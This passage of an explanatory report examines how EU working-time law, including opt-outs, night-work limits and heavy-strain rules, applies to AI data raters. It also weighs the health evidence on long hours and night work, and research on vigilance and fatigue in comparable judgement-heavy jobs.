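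### The opt-out

Under Article 22, a member state may let workers agree individually to exceed the 48-hour average. A trade union can't give this consent for its members. The employer must obtain it first, must not penalise anyone who refuses, and must keep up-to-date records of everyone who works the longer hours. The authorities can inspect the records and restrict or prohibit the extra hours for health or safety reasons.

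Fifteen states use the opt-out, according to the European Commission, but only Bulgaria, Estonia, Cyprus and Malta allow it in every sector. The other eleven restrict it to jobs with a lot of on-call time, such as health care and emergency services. Ordinary rating work is unlikely to qualify, so a labelling firm in Spain, Germany or Poland probably can't use the opt-out for its raters. Ireland and Italy don't allow it at all.

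The Directive sets no maximum for people who opt out, but the rules on daily and weekly rest still apply, so a rater who has opted out normally can't work more than 78 hours a week. Some states add their own caps, such as Estonia's average of 52 hours a week over four months. The Directive has no rule on whether a worker can withdraw from the opt-out, although the European Commission thinks that a right to withdraw follows from the Court's case law. Estonia lets workers withdraw with two weeks' notice. In Malta the notice period depends on the agreement and ranges from seven days to three months.

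It is hard to say how well the safeguards work. Eurofound's *Opting out of the European Working Time Directive* reports that national data on the use of the opt-out are scarce. A rater who fears that her project will end next month may sign a consent form despite any legal protection against penalties for refusing, and records will not show why she signed.

### Who is a night worker

The Directive defines night time as a period of at least seven hours, set by national law, that includes midnight to 5.00. Most states have chosen eight hours, usually from 22.00 to 6.00. A night worker is anyone who normally works at least three hours of her day within that period, or who is likely to work a certain share of her annual hours at night. National law or collective agreement sets that share, which is at least a third in Spain and a quarter in Luxembourg.

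The European Commission reads these two tests as alternatives. Irish law requires both, and sets the share of night work at half of the year's hours. A Dublin rater who alternates between a week of nights and two weeks of days is therefore not a night worker under Irish law, although she would be in most other states. The Commission considers the Irish definition too narrow.

A night worker's normal hours may not exceed an average of eight in each 24-hour period. All her hours count toward this average, including overtime and daytime work. The calculation excludes the weekly 24-hour rest, so a week counts as six 24-hour periods and the limit is 48 hours. Even averaged over a single week, the limit would therefore allow four 12-hour nights.

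States choose the reference period for averaging night work. Ten use four months, while Estonia, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal normally use one week. The European Commission objects that averaging night work over the same four months as the ordinary weekly limit makes the night-work rule pointless, because a 48-hour week spread over six days already averages eight hours a day.

A night worker has the right to a free, confidential health assessment before she starts and at regular intervals afterwards. The interval is one year in Portugal, three in Germany and six in Sweden. If she has health problems recognised as connected with night work, the employer has to move her to suitable day work whenever possible. Moving raters should be easier than moving nurses, because most labels don't have to be produced at night. But a firm that has promised a client in California an answer within the hour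 may still need raters at night.

Night and shift workers must also have health and safety services equivalent to those of other staff, available at all times. If a firm provides a counsellor for day workers who review disturbing images, it probably has to arrange equivalent support during the night shift, and a voicemail service checked the next morning would be hard to defend as equivalent.

### Distressing content and the strict eight-hour maximum

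A tighter rule applies to night workers whose job involves special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain. They may not work more than eight hours in any 24-hour period during which they do night work, and employers can't average the hours over a longer period. EUR-Lex's *Organisation of working time*, the official plain-language summary, gives only the average limit, so a manager who relies on it would miss this rule.

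The Directive leaves the definition of heavy strain to national law and practice or to collective agreements. Reviewing distressing content should qualify in the ordinary sense of the words. A Kenyan labeller told AFP about outlining the wounds of dead people for hours, and if that isn't heavy mental strain, probably little desk work is. But without an EU-wide definition, the same work can qualify in one member state and not in another.

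In ten states, including Ireland, Spain and Poland, employers help to decide which jobs involve heavy strain, often together with workers' representatives and as part of a compulsory risk assessment. An outsourcing firm in Dublin may therefore have to judge whether its own night shift involves heavy strain. It has an incentive to understate the strain, since a finding of heavy strain would end overtime beyond eight hours. But if the firm offers its reviewers counselling because of what they see, it would struggle to justify describing the work as undemanding in its risk assessment.

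Luxembourg and Portugal go further by applying the strict maximum to night work that may reduce a worker's vigilance because it is monotonous or needs sustained concentration. Comparing chatbot answers for hours could meet that description, whatever their subject. Germany and the Netherlands appear not to have put the strict maximum into national law. German law lets a night worker's shift run to ten hours if her average over about a month stays at eight. A reviewer of violent videos in Germany could therefore lawfully work a longer night than someone who labels harmless images in Portugal.

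The European Commission's original 1990 proposal offers another argument for including raters. It gave piece work, assembly-line work and work at a pre-established pace as examples of work that made nights especially burdensome. Someone who earns a few cents per task with a timer running fits these examples closely. The examples are not in the final text, so they do not bind anyone, but they can guide a national court or a union in negotiations.

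An employer that is unsure whether reviewing distressing content at night counts as heavy mental strain would be wise to assume that it does. If its shifts are already eight hours long, this rules out only overtime.

### A European team on American hours

Many developers are in the United States, and some may want raters to be available during American office hours. The client's time zone and national law determine whether this makes a European rater a night worker. The table is based on an assumed client's day of 9.00 to 17.00 and the usual time difference, and it applies only the daily-hours test.

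| Rater's city | Client's city | Local shift | Hours in national night time | Night worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | New York | 15.00 to 23.00 | 1 | No |
| Madrid | San Francisco | 18.00 to 2.00 | 4 | Yes |
| Berlin | San Francisco | 18.00 to 2.00 | 3 | Yes |
| Lisbon | San Francisco | 17.00 to 1.00 | 3 | Yes, but only just |
| Dublin | San Francisco | 17.00 to 1.00 | 1 | No |

The raters in Lisbon and Dublin work the same hours, but only the Lisbon rater counts as a night worker, because night time starts at 22.00 in Portugal and at midnight in Ireland. If the firm gives her a half-hour break at 22.30 that doesn't count as working time, she works only two and a half hours at night and may lose her right to the health assessment.

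In Madrid, all the night-work rules apply to the shift for San Francisco. The firm has to offer each rater a free health assessment before her first shift and keep her average to eight hours a day, which Spain normally calculates over 15 days. She finishes at 2.00 and is entitled to Spain's 12 hours of rest, so she can't start again before 14.00. A compulsory training session at 10.00 would break that rule, because required training is working time. Her last shift of the week ends at 2.00 on Saturday, so the 36 hours of weekly rest that Spain gives private-sector workers last until 14.00 on Sunday.

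Suppose this team reviews violent videos and the risk assessment classifies the work as involving heavy mental strain. With a half-hour break that doesn't count as working time, each rater has worked seven and a half hours by 2.00. If the client then asks for one more batch, a rater can lawfully stay for at most another half-hour. Without that classification, she could stay longer, provided the firm respected the average, her rest periods and Spain's limits on the working day and overtime.

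### Monotonous work and work at a set pace

Article 13 is the provision that fits rating work best. An employer who sets a fixed pattern of work has to consider how to fit the job to the person doing it. The aim is to relieve monotony and "work at a predetermined work-rate", especially by giving breaks during working hours. The article covers all workers, by day and by night. Most of the American raters surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had to meet an average time per task, which amounts to a predetermined work-rate.

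Article 13 is one of the Directive's vaguest provisions. It doesn't specify how long monotonous work may continue, how many breaks are enough or what pace is too fast. An employer only has to take into account the principle of adapting work to the worker, so one that considered extra breaks and decided against them may have complied. Czechia and Estonia require additional breaks for monotonous work or work at a set rate. Bulgaria and Poland require employers to organise work to minimise strain, while many other states rely on general safety law.

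Article 13 probably helps raters mainly in negotiation. A works council could cite it when asking for ten minutes away from the screen every hour, or for a mix of long and short tasks. Its wording is so general that a court is less likely to order a particular schedule.

### What "adequate rest" means

The Directive defines "adequate rest" as regular rest periods that are long and continuous enough to keep tired workers from injuring themselves, their colleagues or other people, and from damaging their own health in the short or longer term. The definition doesn't mention the quality of the work. A rater's rest can therefore be adequate even if her last hundred labels of the day are worthless, as long as she is in good health and hurts nobody.

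The words about injuring other people are a weak basis for bringing in label quality. They fit a tired bus driver who hits a pedestrian far better than a tired rater. Suppose a rater prefers the chatbot answer that buries its warning against mixing bleach and vinegar, and a user of the trained model later breathes in chlorine gas. That label is only one of thousands behind the model, so tracing the injury to the rater's missed sleep would be close to impossible.

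The definition also has little direct effect on raters. The preamble says that all workers should have adequate rest periods, but the binding articles use the term only for transport crews, offshore workers and people on fishing vessels, most of whom fall outside the ordinary rest rules. An office rater is entitled to the fixed hours of rest in Articles 3 to 5, whether or not they are enough to keep her labels accurate.

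## Weighing the health evidence on long hours and night work

A developer or a government has to decide whether to adopt the Directive's 48-hour limit for raters it doesn't cover, and that decision depends partly on whether long hours make people ill. The most widely quoted evidence is a 2021 estimate by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the ILO that long hours caused 745,000 deaths worldwide in 2016. The estimate concerns people who work at least 55 hours a week, so it doesn't directly support a 48-hour limit, and some of its assumptions are open to doubt.

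### How WHO and the ILO arrived at 745,000 deaths

The estimate in *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021) combines the number of people who work long hours with how much higher their risk is. The risk figures come from two reviews by expert groups that WHO and the ILO assembled. *The effect of exposure to long working hours on ischaemic heart disease* (Li, Pega and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of heart disease caused by narrowed arteries, with about 769,000 participants. *The effect of exposure to long working hours on stroke* (Descatha, Sembajwe and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 22 studies with about 840,000 participants.

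Both groups relied mainly on cohort studies, in which researchers ask people about their working hours and then follow their health for years. They compared people who worked 41 to 48, 49 to 54 and at least 55 hours a week, including second jobs, with people who worked 35 to 40. They left out anyone who worked less than 35 hours, because some people work short weeks when they are already ill. People who worked at least 55 hours had a 35% higher risk of stroke (relative risk, or RR, 1.35) and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease (RR 1.17).

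The risk of stroke remains small even after a 35% increase. Descatha and colleagues use a Danish baseline of 150 strokes a year per 100,000 people on standard hours, which would rise to about 203 among people who work 55 hours or more. That is one extra stroke a year for roughly every 1,900 people working those longer hours.

Pega and colleagues used 2,324 surveys from 154 countries to estimate how many people work at least 55 hours a week. In 2016 about 488 million people did, or 8.9% of those aged 15 and over. The share was 11.7% in WHO's South-East Asia region and 3.5% in Europe.

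The two quantities go into a standard formula for the share of deaths that would not have happened if everyone had worked 35 to 40 hours:

share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people who work long hours. If the normal risk is 1, p(RR − 1) is the extra risk averaged over the whole population, and the formula divides it by the total risk. For stroke, p(RR − 1) is 0.089 × 0.35, or about 0.031, which gives a share of 3.0%. The published share of stroke deaths is 6.9%, or 398,000 out of 5.7 million.

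The gap arises because 8.9% is the proportion working long hours in a single year. Pega's team assumed that the harm takes about ten years to appear, so for deaths in 2016 they looked at the years 2001 to 2010. They simulated how people in each country move between hour bands from one year to the next, and counted a person as exposed if she had worked 55 hours or more in any of those ten years. Someone who did so in 2001 and 2002 and then cut back counts in full. Many more people have had one such year in ten than are having one now. The team also ran the calculation separately for each country, sex and age group before adding up the deaths, which gives more weight to groups in which strokes are common. Working the formula backwards shows the average exposure behind the published share:

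p = 0.069 / (0.931 × 0.35) ≈ 0.21

About 21% of people, weighted by stroke deaths, therefore counted as exposed to long hours. The same reasoning explains the gap for heart disease, where an exposure rate of 8.9% would attribute 1.5% of deaths to long hours, but the published share is 3.7%, or 347,000 deaths.

### How firm the estimate is

The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the rule that one year in ten is enough to place someone in a band of working hours. When Pega and colleagues instead assigned people to the band in which they had spent the most years, the estimate fell substantially, and they acknowledge that their main method may overstate the harm. Changing the ten-year period to eight or twelve years made much less difference.

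The stroke figure's second weakness is that the 35% comes from seven studies of people who survived a stroke. For deaths from stroke, Descatha's group found an increase of only 8%, which could easily be chance, and rated the evidence inadequate. Pega's team applied the 35% to deaths anyway because they saw no evidence that the two risks differ. Using 8% with the same exposure would reduce the estimate from 398,000 stroke deaths to just under 100,000. The lower estimate isn't reliable either, since nine of the ten studies behind the 8% counted fatal and non-fatal strokes together. But the gap shows how much the result depends on which of two defensible figures is used. The 17% for heart disease also comes mostly from mixed studies, with only two of its 16 counting deaths alone.

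The published range of uncertainty, about 706,000 to 785,000 deaths, looks too narrow. The review's range for the increase in stroke risk is 13% to 61%, and putting those two values into the formula gives about 3% to 11% of stroke deaths. Pega's team reports 6.4% to 7.5%, probably because errors for different countries partly cancel out in the world total. They shouldn't cancel that much, since every country's estimate uses the same relative risk.

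WHO's announcement, reprinted by PAHO, its regional office for the Americas, as *Long working hours increasing deaths from heart disease and stroke* (2021), stated that long hours "led to" the deaths. The underlying paper concedes that nobody can be certain the link is causal. Virtanen and Kivimäki (2018), in *Long Working Hours and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, knew of no trial that had randomly assigned people to longer or shorter hours and compared their heart disease, and such a trial is hard to imagine. The announcement also highlighted a 29% rise in deaths since 2000. Most of that rise reflects growth in total deaths from heart disease and stroke, because the share attributable to long hours barely changed.

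Long hours probably do cause many strokes worldwide, but the 745,000 figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

### Do the studies support a limit at 48 hours?

The reviews by Li's and Descatha's groups also cover people who work less than 55 hours a week. In the table, a value of 1 means the same risk as working 35 to 40 hours, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

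| Weekly hours | New heart disease | Death from heart disease | New stroke | Death from stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–48 | 0.98 (0.91–1.07) | 0.99 (0.88–1.12) | 1.04 (0.94–1.14) | 1.01 (0.91–1.12) |
| 49–54 | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) | 1.13 (1.00–1.28) | 1.13 (0.99–1.29) |
| 55 or more | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) | 1.17 (1.05–1.31) | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) | 1.08 (0.89–1.31) |

For people who work 41 to 48 hours, all four figures are within 4% of 1. They show no sign that a 48-hour week is worse for the heart than a 40-hour one, although the data can't exclude a small increase in risk. The reviewers rated this evidence "inadequate", which in their scheme means it supports no conclusion either way.

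For people working 49 to 54 hours a week, the only statistically significant result is a 13% increase in new strokes. It is barely significant, with a confidence interval that starts at 1.001. Descatha's group rated this evidence "limited", meaning that they saw a link but couldn't rule out chance, bias or other causes with reasonable confidence. Both groups rated the evidence "sufficient" only for 55 hours or more.

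A legislator who wanted to prohibit only the hours with reasonably well-documented harm would therefore set the limit at 55. A limit of 48 adds a safety margin of seven hours. The stroke result for 49 to 54 hours and the difficulty of counting hours accurately are both reasons to want some margin, but the data give no specific reason to choose 48. The ILO's first convention set that limit in 1919, long before the research, and the demand for a 48-hour week was already part of the Treaty of Versailles, according to *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (Rugulies, 2024).

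Two Danish studies come closer to testing the Directive's threshold, because they compared people who worked more than 48 hours a week with people who worked 32 to 40. As Rugulies reports, Hannerz and colleagues followed about 146,000 workers and found 7% more heart disease above 48 hours, a difference that could be due to chance. Their second study found no increase in strokes overall but did find more haemorrhagic strokes, which are caused by bleeding. A later French study found the same pattern.

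Averaging hours creates a further mismatch because the Directive permits eight 60-hour weeks in every 17 if the other weeks are short enough. Most health studies grouped people by weekly hours and can't show whether this pattern is better or worse than a steady 48. But one of the seven studies behind the 35% figure, by Fadel and colleagues in France, counted people as exposed to long hours if they worked more than ten hours a day on over 50 days a year. A rater who works her 60-hour weeks as five 12-hour days has 40 such days in each 17-week period, or about 120 a year. She would count as exposed in that study even though her employer complied with the 48-hour limit. A cap on each week or each day would protect her more than a lower average would.

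### The dispute over heart disease

A few months after Li's review appeared, Kivimäki, Virtanen and colleagues (2020) argued in *The WHO/ILO report on long working hours and ischaemic heart disease* that the reviewers had misapplied their own rating scheme. The critics knew the data well because Kivimäki had led a 2015 analysis of more than 600,000 people that supplied many of the studies in both WHO/ILO reviews.

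Their first point was about the quality of the evidence. Reviewers can call evidence "sufficient" only if they can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that something else about people who work long hours, such as smoking, explains their illness. In the studies with a higher risk of bias, people who worked at least 55 hours a week had 20% more new heart disease. In the better studies the increase was 8%, and the confidence interval ran from a 7% decrease to a 25% increase, which includes no effect.

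Their second point was that the risk seems to depend on social position. Li and colleagues had found a 43% increase among people of low socioeconomic status and none among people of high status. When Kivimäki's group added a newer study, the relative risk in high-status occupations was 0.85, which does not support an extra risk there. They wanted to restrict the conclusion to low-status occupations, and called for more research even there.

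Li, Rugulies and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis on exposure to long working hours*, replied that the evidence did support the original rating. One disagreement is about how to treat smoking, diet and exercise. Researchers should adjust for smoking if smokers happen to work longer hours, but if long hours lead people to smoke, adjusting for it removes part of the harm they are trying to measure. Rugulies describes this question as unsettled. Pega and colleagues report that the expert group considered the evidence on social position inconclusive for a worldwide estimate because it came only from high-income European countries.

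Kivimäki's group seems to have the better argument about the rating. If the better studies taken alone don't show a clear effect, it is hard to see how anyone has ruled out bias with reasonable confidence, so "limited" would have been the more natural rating. Its defenders can fairly point out that the gap between stronger and weaker studies could be due to chance. An increase in risk of around 10% remains plausible, and the case for harm is stronger for people in low-status jobs.

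The objection about quality doesn't apply to stroke, where the studies with a low risk of bias gave an increase of 40%, slightly more than the overall figure of 35%. However, a separate review, *Work Exposures and Development of Cardiovascular Diseases* (2022), rated the evidence on long hours and stroke inadequate, though it included only four studies, against 22 in Descatha's review. A 2018 analysis that pooled fatal and non-fatal strokes from 16 studies found an increase of 21%, which may be a safer figure to use than 35%.

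### Depression and stress

Raters complain of exhaustion far more often than of heart trouble, so the effect of long hours on mental health is also relevant. *The effect of exposure to long working hours on depression* (Rugulies, Sørensen and colleagues, 2021), the WHO/ILO review of that question, covers 22 cohort studies with about 110,000 participants in 32 countries. The odds of developing depression were 5% higher at 41 to 48 hours a week, 6% higher at 49 to 54 and 8% higher at 55 or more. All three increases were within the range of chance, and the reviewers rated the evidence inadequate in every band. WHO and the ILO therefore published no estimate of how much depression long hours cause.

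The studies may have missed some cases of depression because most of them measured it only twice, at the start and at a later follow-up. Someone who became depressed and recovered between the two measurements would count as healthy throughout. Some people also cut their hours when they start to feel low, which would make long hours look safer than they are.

The evidence for milder distress is somewhat better. Rugulies and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis by Virtanen and colleagues that pooled 28 studies and separated depression from psychological distress, a broader category that includes strain and anxiety. Long hours were linked to 18% higher odds of distress (confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.06 to 1.32) and 9% higher odds of depression, though the depression result could have been due to chance. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. For both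 outcomes combined, the odds were 50% higher in Asian studies, 11% higher in European studies and no higher in North American studies. Local working conditions or differences in how people answer questionnaires may explain this pattern.

A modest effect on distress therefore looks likely, and an effect on clinical depression is possible but unproven. Neither result supports a particular limit on hours. For raters who review violent or sexual material, weekly hours are probably the wrong thing to measure. Thirty hours of such work could easily do more damage than fifty hours of ranking search results, and none of these studies separated the two kinds of work. A limit on hours of exposure to such material has a plausible rationale, but it needs its own evidence.

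### Night work and cancer

In 2019 a working group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, classified night shift work as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). IARC had put shift work that disrupts the body clock in the same category in 2007. Group 2A ranks below Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which includes tobacco smoke, and above Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic".

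Night work is classified in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". "Probably" describes how strong the evidence is that night work can cause cancer. It doesn't mean that a night worker will probably get cancer, or indicate how large the risk is. Red meat is also in Group 2A, and two things in the same group can differ greatly in how many cancers they cause.

The working group based its conclusion on three kinds of evidence. Studies of night workers showed more cancers of the breast, prostate, colon and rectum, but IARC rated this human evidence as limited because bias and other causes could explain the link. Experiments that shifted the light-dark cycle gave sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. The group also found strong evidence in animals of how the damage might happen, for example through effects on the immune system and on hormones that follow the body clock.

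Human studies of night work and breast cancer conflict. In 2016 Travis and colleagues at Oxford combined ten studies, covering about 1.4 million women in total, and found nearly the same rate of breast cancer in women who had worked nights and women who had not, even after 20 years or more of night work. But many of the women were past working age when researchers began to follow them, so the analysis could have missed a risk that fades after people stop working nights.

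IARC's classification is a reason to avoid unnecessary night work, and much night-time rating is unnecessary. It does not establish a safe number of nights. It also does little to support the Directive's eight-hour average limit for night workers, because a rater who works eight hours on five nights a week for ten years complies with that limit and still has the kind of exposure that worried the working group.

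### Night work, sleep and the heart

Sleep loss is the least controversial harm of night work, and unlike cancer or heart disease, it begins with the first shift. People who work at night have to sleep by day, when their body clock, daylight and noise make it harder to sleep. In a 2003 review of studies that recorded shift workers' brain activity, the Swedish sleep researcher Torbjörn Åkerstedt reported that these workers slept one to four hours less by day than at night.

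The findings on heart disease point towards harm but are less consistent. Rugulies summarises the main ones. A 2018 review of shift work by Torquati and colleagues found that after the first five years, each additional five years was associated with a 7% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Su and colleagues estimated a 15% increase in cardiovascular deaths among night workers, but from only four studies. Two studies of healthcare workers in Stockholm linked frequent night shifts to heart disease and to diseases of the brain's blood vessels, including stroke. A Danish study used day-by-day payroll records, which are more reliable than memory, and found a higher risk of heart disease among men who worked nights but not among women.

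In 2024, Jankowiak and colleagues reported a five-year follow-up of employees in and around Mainz, Germany. Compared with people who did no night work, the risk of cardiovascular disease was 19% higher in those who did a little, 32% higher in the middle group and 14% higher in those who did the most. If night work damaged the heart, one would expect the last group to have the highest risk. But so few people in the night-work groups fell ill that the figures are too imprecise to show a pattern or rule one out.

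The Stockholm researchers found higher risks of stroke and related disease among people who worked nights often or many nights in a row. An employer acting on this would limit how many nights each rater works, both in total and in a row. The Directive limits neither, except through its weekly rest requirement.

### How far the findings apply to raters

No study in the WHO/ILO reviews followed people who label data for a living, so applying the results to raters requires judging which participants they resemble.

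Raters work sitting down, and statisticians would class most of them as clerical or professional workers. One of the studies in Descatha's review gives stroke results by occupation. Among people who worked at least 55 hours a week, craft workers and machine operators had about three times the normal risk. The risk was 29% higher for professionals and 63% higher for clerical staff, but the study had so few cases that both increases, and the differences between occupations, could be due to chance. Desk work may carry its own risk. Pega's team thinks long hours damage the heart partly through physical inactivity, and a rater who works 60 hours a week sits for nearly all of them.

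Social position is hard to assign to raters. Researchers measure it by income, education or type of job, which usually give similar results. But a Kenyan graduate who earns $200 a month from labelling ranks high by education and low by income. If the extra risk comes from money worries and having little control over one's work, she belongs with the low-status group, for whom the evidence linking long hours to heart disease is strongest. A chemist who earns $150 an hour writing rubrics resembles the people for whom Kivimäki's group found no extra risk.

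Another problem is that the heart-disease and stroke studies come from the Americas, Europe and WHO's Western Pacific region. These regions include the Philippines but not Kenya or India. The WHO/ILO estimate of deaths is highest for South-East Asia, the region that includes India, but the estimate is based on the assumption that long hours raise the risk there by as much as they do elsewhere.

Working from home could raise or lower the risk. A home-based rater has no commute, which may leave more time for sleep and exercise. But her work can spread over the whole day if she has to watch for tasks, and surveys of working hours probably miss unpaid waiting. The definition of long hours in the reviews includes second jobs, which is right for raters. Someone who spends 30 hours a week rating and 30 working in a shop belongs in the band for 55 hours or more. The 13 EU states that add up a worker's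 hours across all contracts are closer to the medical evidence than those that count each contract separately.

The biggest difference is time, because many rating projects last only months and the diseases take years to develop. In the French study, Fadel and colleagues found that the risk of stroke rose clearly only after about ten years of long hours. Most of the deaths in the WHO/ILO estimate were of people aged 60 to 79 who had worked long hours after the age of 45. A 25-year-old who rates chatbot answers for 60 hours a week over one summer and then returns to a normal job is very unlikely to have a stroke because of it. If she keeps taking such projects, she accumulates the same exposure as someone who worked the same hours in one job, but no single client will have caused it. This is a good argument for a law that applies to every employer, but a weaker reason to expect a developer's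 limit on a six-month project to prevent disease.

Night work is different because people lose sleep immediately. A rater on overnight shifts near Manila sleeps badly this week, even if the project ends soon. The evidence applies reasonably well to her, because she works through the night as hospital staff do. It applies less well to a rater in Madrid who works San Francisco hours, because she finishes at 2 a.m. and can still sleep for eight hours.

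## What comparable jobs show about accuracy over a shift

A rater who finishes at 2 a.m. may sleep enough to stay healthy but still label badly in her last hour, and studies of heart disease don't measure that. Apart from studies of data labelling itself, the closest evidence comes from jobs in which people make one judgement after another and a computer records each one, such as reading X-rays or answering medical calls. Much of that evidence contradicts the common assumption that people get steadily worse during a shift.

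### Four kinds of fatigue

People use the word "fatigue" for at least four problems, which build up over different lengths of time and need different remedies.

| Problem | When it builds up | Limit in the Directive that acts on it | What a schedule can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining attention | Within a session, over minutes or hours | The break in a working day of more than six hours | Shorter sessions, changes of task |
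| Sleep loss | Over one or more short nights | 11 hours of daily rest | A later start after a late finish |
| The body clock's low point | Every night, roughly from 3.00 to 6.00 | Limits on the length of night work | Moving the work to the daytime |
| Exhaustion | Over weeks | The 48-hour average, weekly rest and annual leave | A cap on each single week |

A rater on her fifth consecutive night shift near Manila may have all four problems at once, and a remedy for one may not help the others. A ten-minute break, for example, doesn't replace a lost night's sleep. The Directive addresses body-clock problems especially poorly, because it limits how long night workers work but doesn't stop anyone from working at 4 a.m.

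### Attention in the first hour

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about half an hour on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They also missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of laboratory work that has reproduced the decline with many kinds of sights and sounds. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) notes that its cause is still in dispute.

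Part of the dispute matters a good deal for labels. An observer may miss a signal because she has become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because she now wants more evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates the two by using false alarms as well as hits. It measures the ability to tell signals apart, called sensitivity, as:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

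Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a fresh rater flags 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Three hours later she flags only 68% of the harmful answers. If her false-alarm rate has risen to 18%, her d′ has dropped to about 1.38 and she has become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. If it has fallen to 5%, her d′ is still about 2.11, so she can tell them apart about as well as before, but an answer must now seem worse before she flags it.

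Averaging several raters' labels reduces the mistakes that occur when tired raters get worse at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones. But if most raters become more reluctant to flag answers as they tire, the averaged label will still be too lenient on harmful answers.

In 1995 See and colleagues pooled the existing experiments and concluded that sensitivity does fall in a wide range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms even at the start. The false-alarm rate then has no room to fall, so a stricter threshold looks like lost sensitivity. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and mixed in some animals without four legs. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal names, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson's group had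 ignored much of the older literature. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will be enough, and add that people sometimes stop looking. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that a detection rate alone can't distinguish the explanations. Developers can at least avoid that measurement problem by also recording false alarms.

### A million mammograms

Breast screening is probably the closest large-scale parallel to rating. An expert looks at one woman's X-rays after another, working at their own pace, and decides whether to recall each woman for more tests. In England two experts read every case. If both tire towards the end of a batch, they may miss cancers in the same women, so a trial at 46 centres had the second expert read some batches in reverse order. Reversing the order had no effect, according to the 2016 results, which covered more than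 a million women. However, the sessions were short, with only 35 women in a typical batch.

Many experts read several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's time stamps to study longer sessions. They analysed the decisions of 360 experts on 1.07 million women, following each expert through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. At the median speed of 36 seconds per case, that is two hours of reading. The experts caught the same share of cancers throughout, but the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55.

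The experts' judgements therefore changed with time on task. Their sensitivity (d′) held steady, but their threshold for recalling a woman rose, which improved accuracy because they began each session overcautious. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and about 610,000 women found a similar shift. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19%, but the number of cancers detected also fell by 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian readers started from a different threshold, so becoming stricter reduced their cancer detection more. They also caution that the two countries' screening programmes differ in other ways.

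The English experts could stop when they liked, for example when they felt their attention slipping, so the result doesn't show what happens to someone who has to continue.

### Short breaks

Breaks usually help in laboratory studies, though Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that some studies found no benefit. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. Telling observers how well they were doing could do the same, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed targets and the slowing of reactions.

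Safety rules have followed the laboratory findings. EU aviation rules limit continuous viewing of baggage X-rays to about 20 minutes, and English guidance on cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. A study at an international airport compared screeners who kept to 20-minute sessions with others who could work for up to an hour and choose when to stop. Both groups detected the same share of the fake weapons and bombs that software inserted into the images. Detection declined over time only when the bags came quickly, and screeners felt more engaged when they controlled their own breaks. But only 22 people took part, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

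Breaks can also change the threshold. The English mammogram readers began the day recalling 5% of women. That rate fell during the session, then rose to about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. A developer that adds breaks may therefore see labels shift slightly after each one, even if the raters weren't tired beforehand.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose their own breaks. That seems sensible for salaried radiologists, but raters paid by the task lose money whenever they pause, so their decision to keep working is poor evidence that they aren't tired.

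### When the order of cases looks like fatigue

The best-known evidence that tired people make different decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

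Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that judges could also produce the pattern by not starting long cases just before a break. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge who never tires has five minutes left before lunch and can roughly guess how long the next case will take. She can fit in 46% of the cases that will end unfavourably but only 12% of those that will end favourably, so she leaves most of the favourable ones until after the break. Glöckner simulated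 such a judge and got a decline similar in shape and size to the real one. Hunger or tiredness may still have played a part, but the simulation leaves the size of any such effect unknown. Twenty-three laboratories also tested a proposed mechanism, that one mentally tiring task worsens performance on the next, and found almost no effect.

The same problem arises in a labelling queue. If raters skip long, difficult items near the end of a shift, the last hour's labels will differ from the first hour's even if nobody is tired.

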